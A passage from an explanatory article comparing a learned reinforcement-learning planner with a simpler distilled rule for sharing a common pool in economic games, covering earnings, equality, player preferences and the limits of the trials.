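| 190 | 32% | 15.4 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.2% | 0.07 |

Suppose the pool is full, one player returns nothing, and the others return 80% of what they get. The pool falls to 168, and the rule next offers the free rider less than 1 unit. If the others return 80% again, the pool recovers to about 187 and the rule offers the free rider about 11. The rule punishes free riding briefly, then raises the player's offer as the pool recovers.

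In a trial with 40 groups per scheme, the rule and the learned planner both produced higher earnings than proportional offers, and didn't differ significantly in earnings. The rule distributed earnings more equally than the other two schemes. Koster and colleagues then retrained the planner on a larger set of 990 games and compared it with the rule in 80 groups per scheme. This time the planner produced higher earnings, but the rule still distributed them more equally. The planner's training objective included only total earnings. In simulations reported in the preprint, adding a penalty for inequality to that objective made outcomes more equal but lowered the total.

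Players clearly preferred the rule to the learned planner. They rated it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. But the instructions explained how the rule worked, while players with the learned planner were told only that it aimed to help everyone earn as much as possible, so some of the preference may be due to the explanation. Still, a neural network is hard to explain in a few sentences, so being easy to explain is a real advantage of the rule.

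*The AI Economist* (2020) had earlier also tested a fixed scheme taken from a learned one. It trained a tax planner with artificial agents in a simulated economy, then used one of the resulting tax schedules with people recruited online. The schedule transferred without extensive adjustment, although people often scored lower than the artificial agents had.

### Learning to discover, rules to apply

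These trials suggest using a flexible learner to discover a scheme and a structured rule to apply it. None of the three original fixed rules in the common-pool game varied how equally the pool was divided according to its size. The learned planner did, and Koster and colleagues found that a rule with a single fitted number reproduced most of the benefit. The final scheme was highly structured, but the designers didn't have to know all of that structure at the start.

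It's less clear that the designers needed a neural network to discover the rule. A designer who had thought of using the pool's size could have tested the same family of rules on the virtual players and found the same exponent. The virtual players may have been the more important tool, since they predicted how people would respond to the new rule without being trained on any games played under it. The learned planner helped by pointing the designers toward a rule they hadn't considered.

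A fixed rule could also stop working if the game changed. In the preprint's simulations, the learned planner still did well with a larger pool or faster growth than in training, but Koster and colleagues did not test this with people. None of the trials was designed to isolate the effect of built-in structure. The learned planner and the distilled rule it was compared with differed in inputs, memory, mathematical form and explanation.

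The games also differ from most in earlier experiments. The planner divides a fund that belongs to the group, so no player has to pay another out of their own reward. Four strangers play for less than an hour for small sums, and all the participants came from the UK and the US. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) points out that this setup leaves open whether an adaptive planner can sustain cooperation in larger networks with many overlapping local pools.

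People might also learn to exploit a scheme if they used it for longer or had more to gain. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that learned schemes are not guaranteed to withstand strategic players. Participants who know that their games will become training data could even change how they play to influence the resulting scheme.
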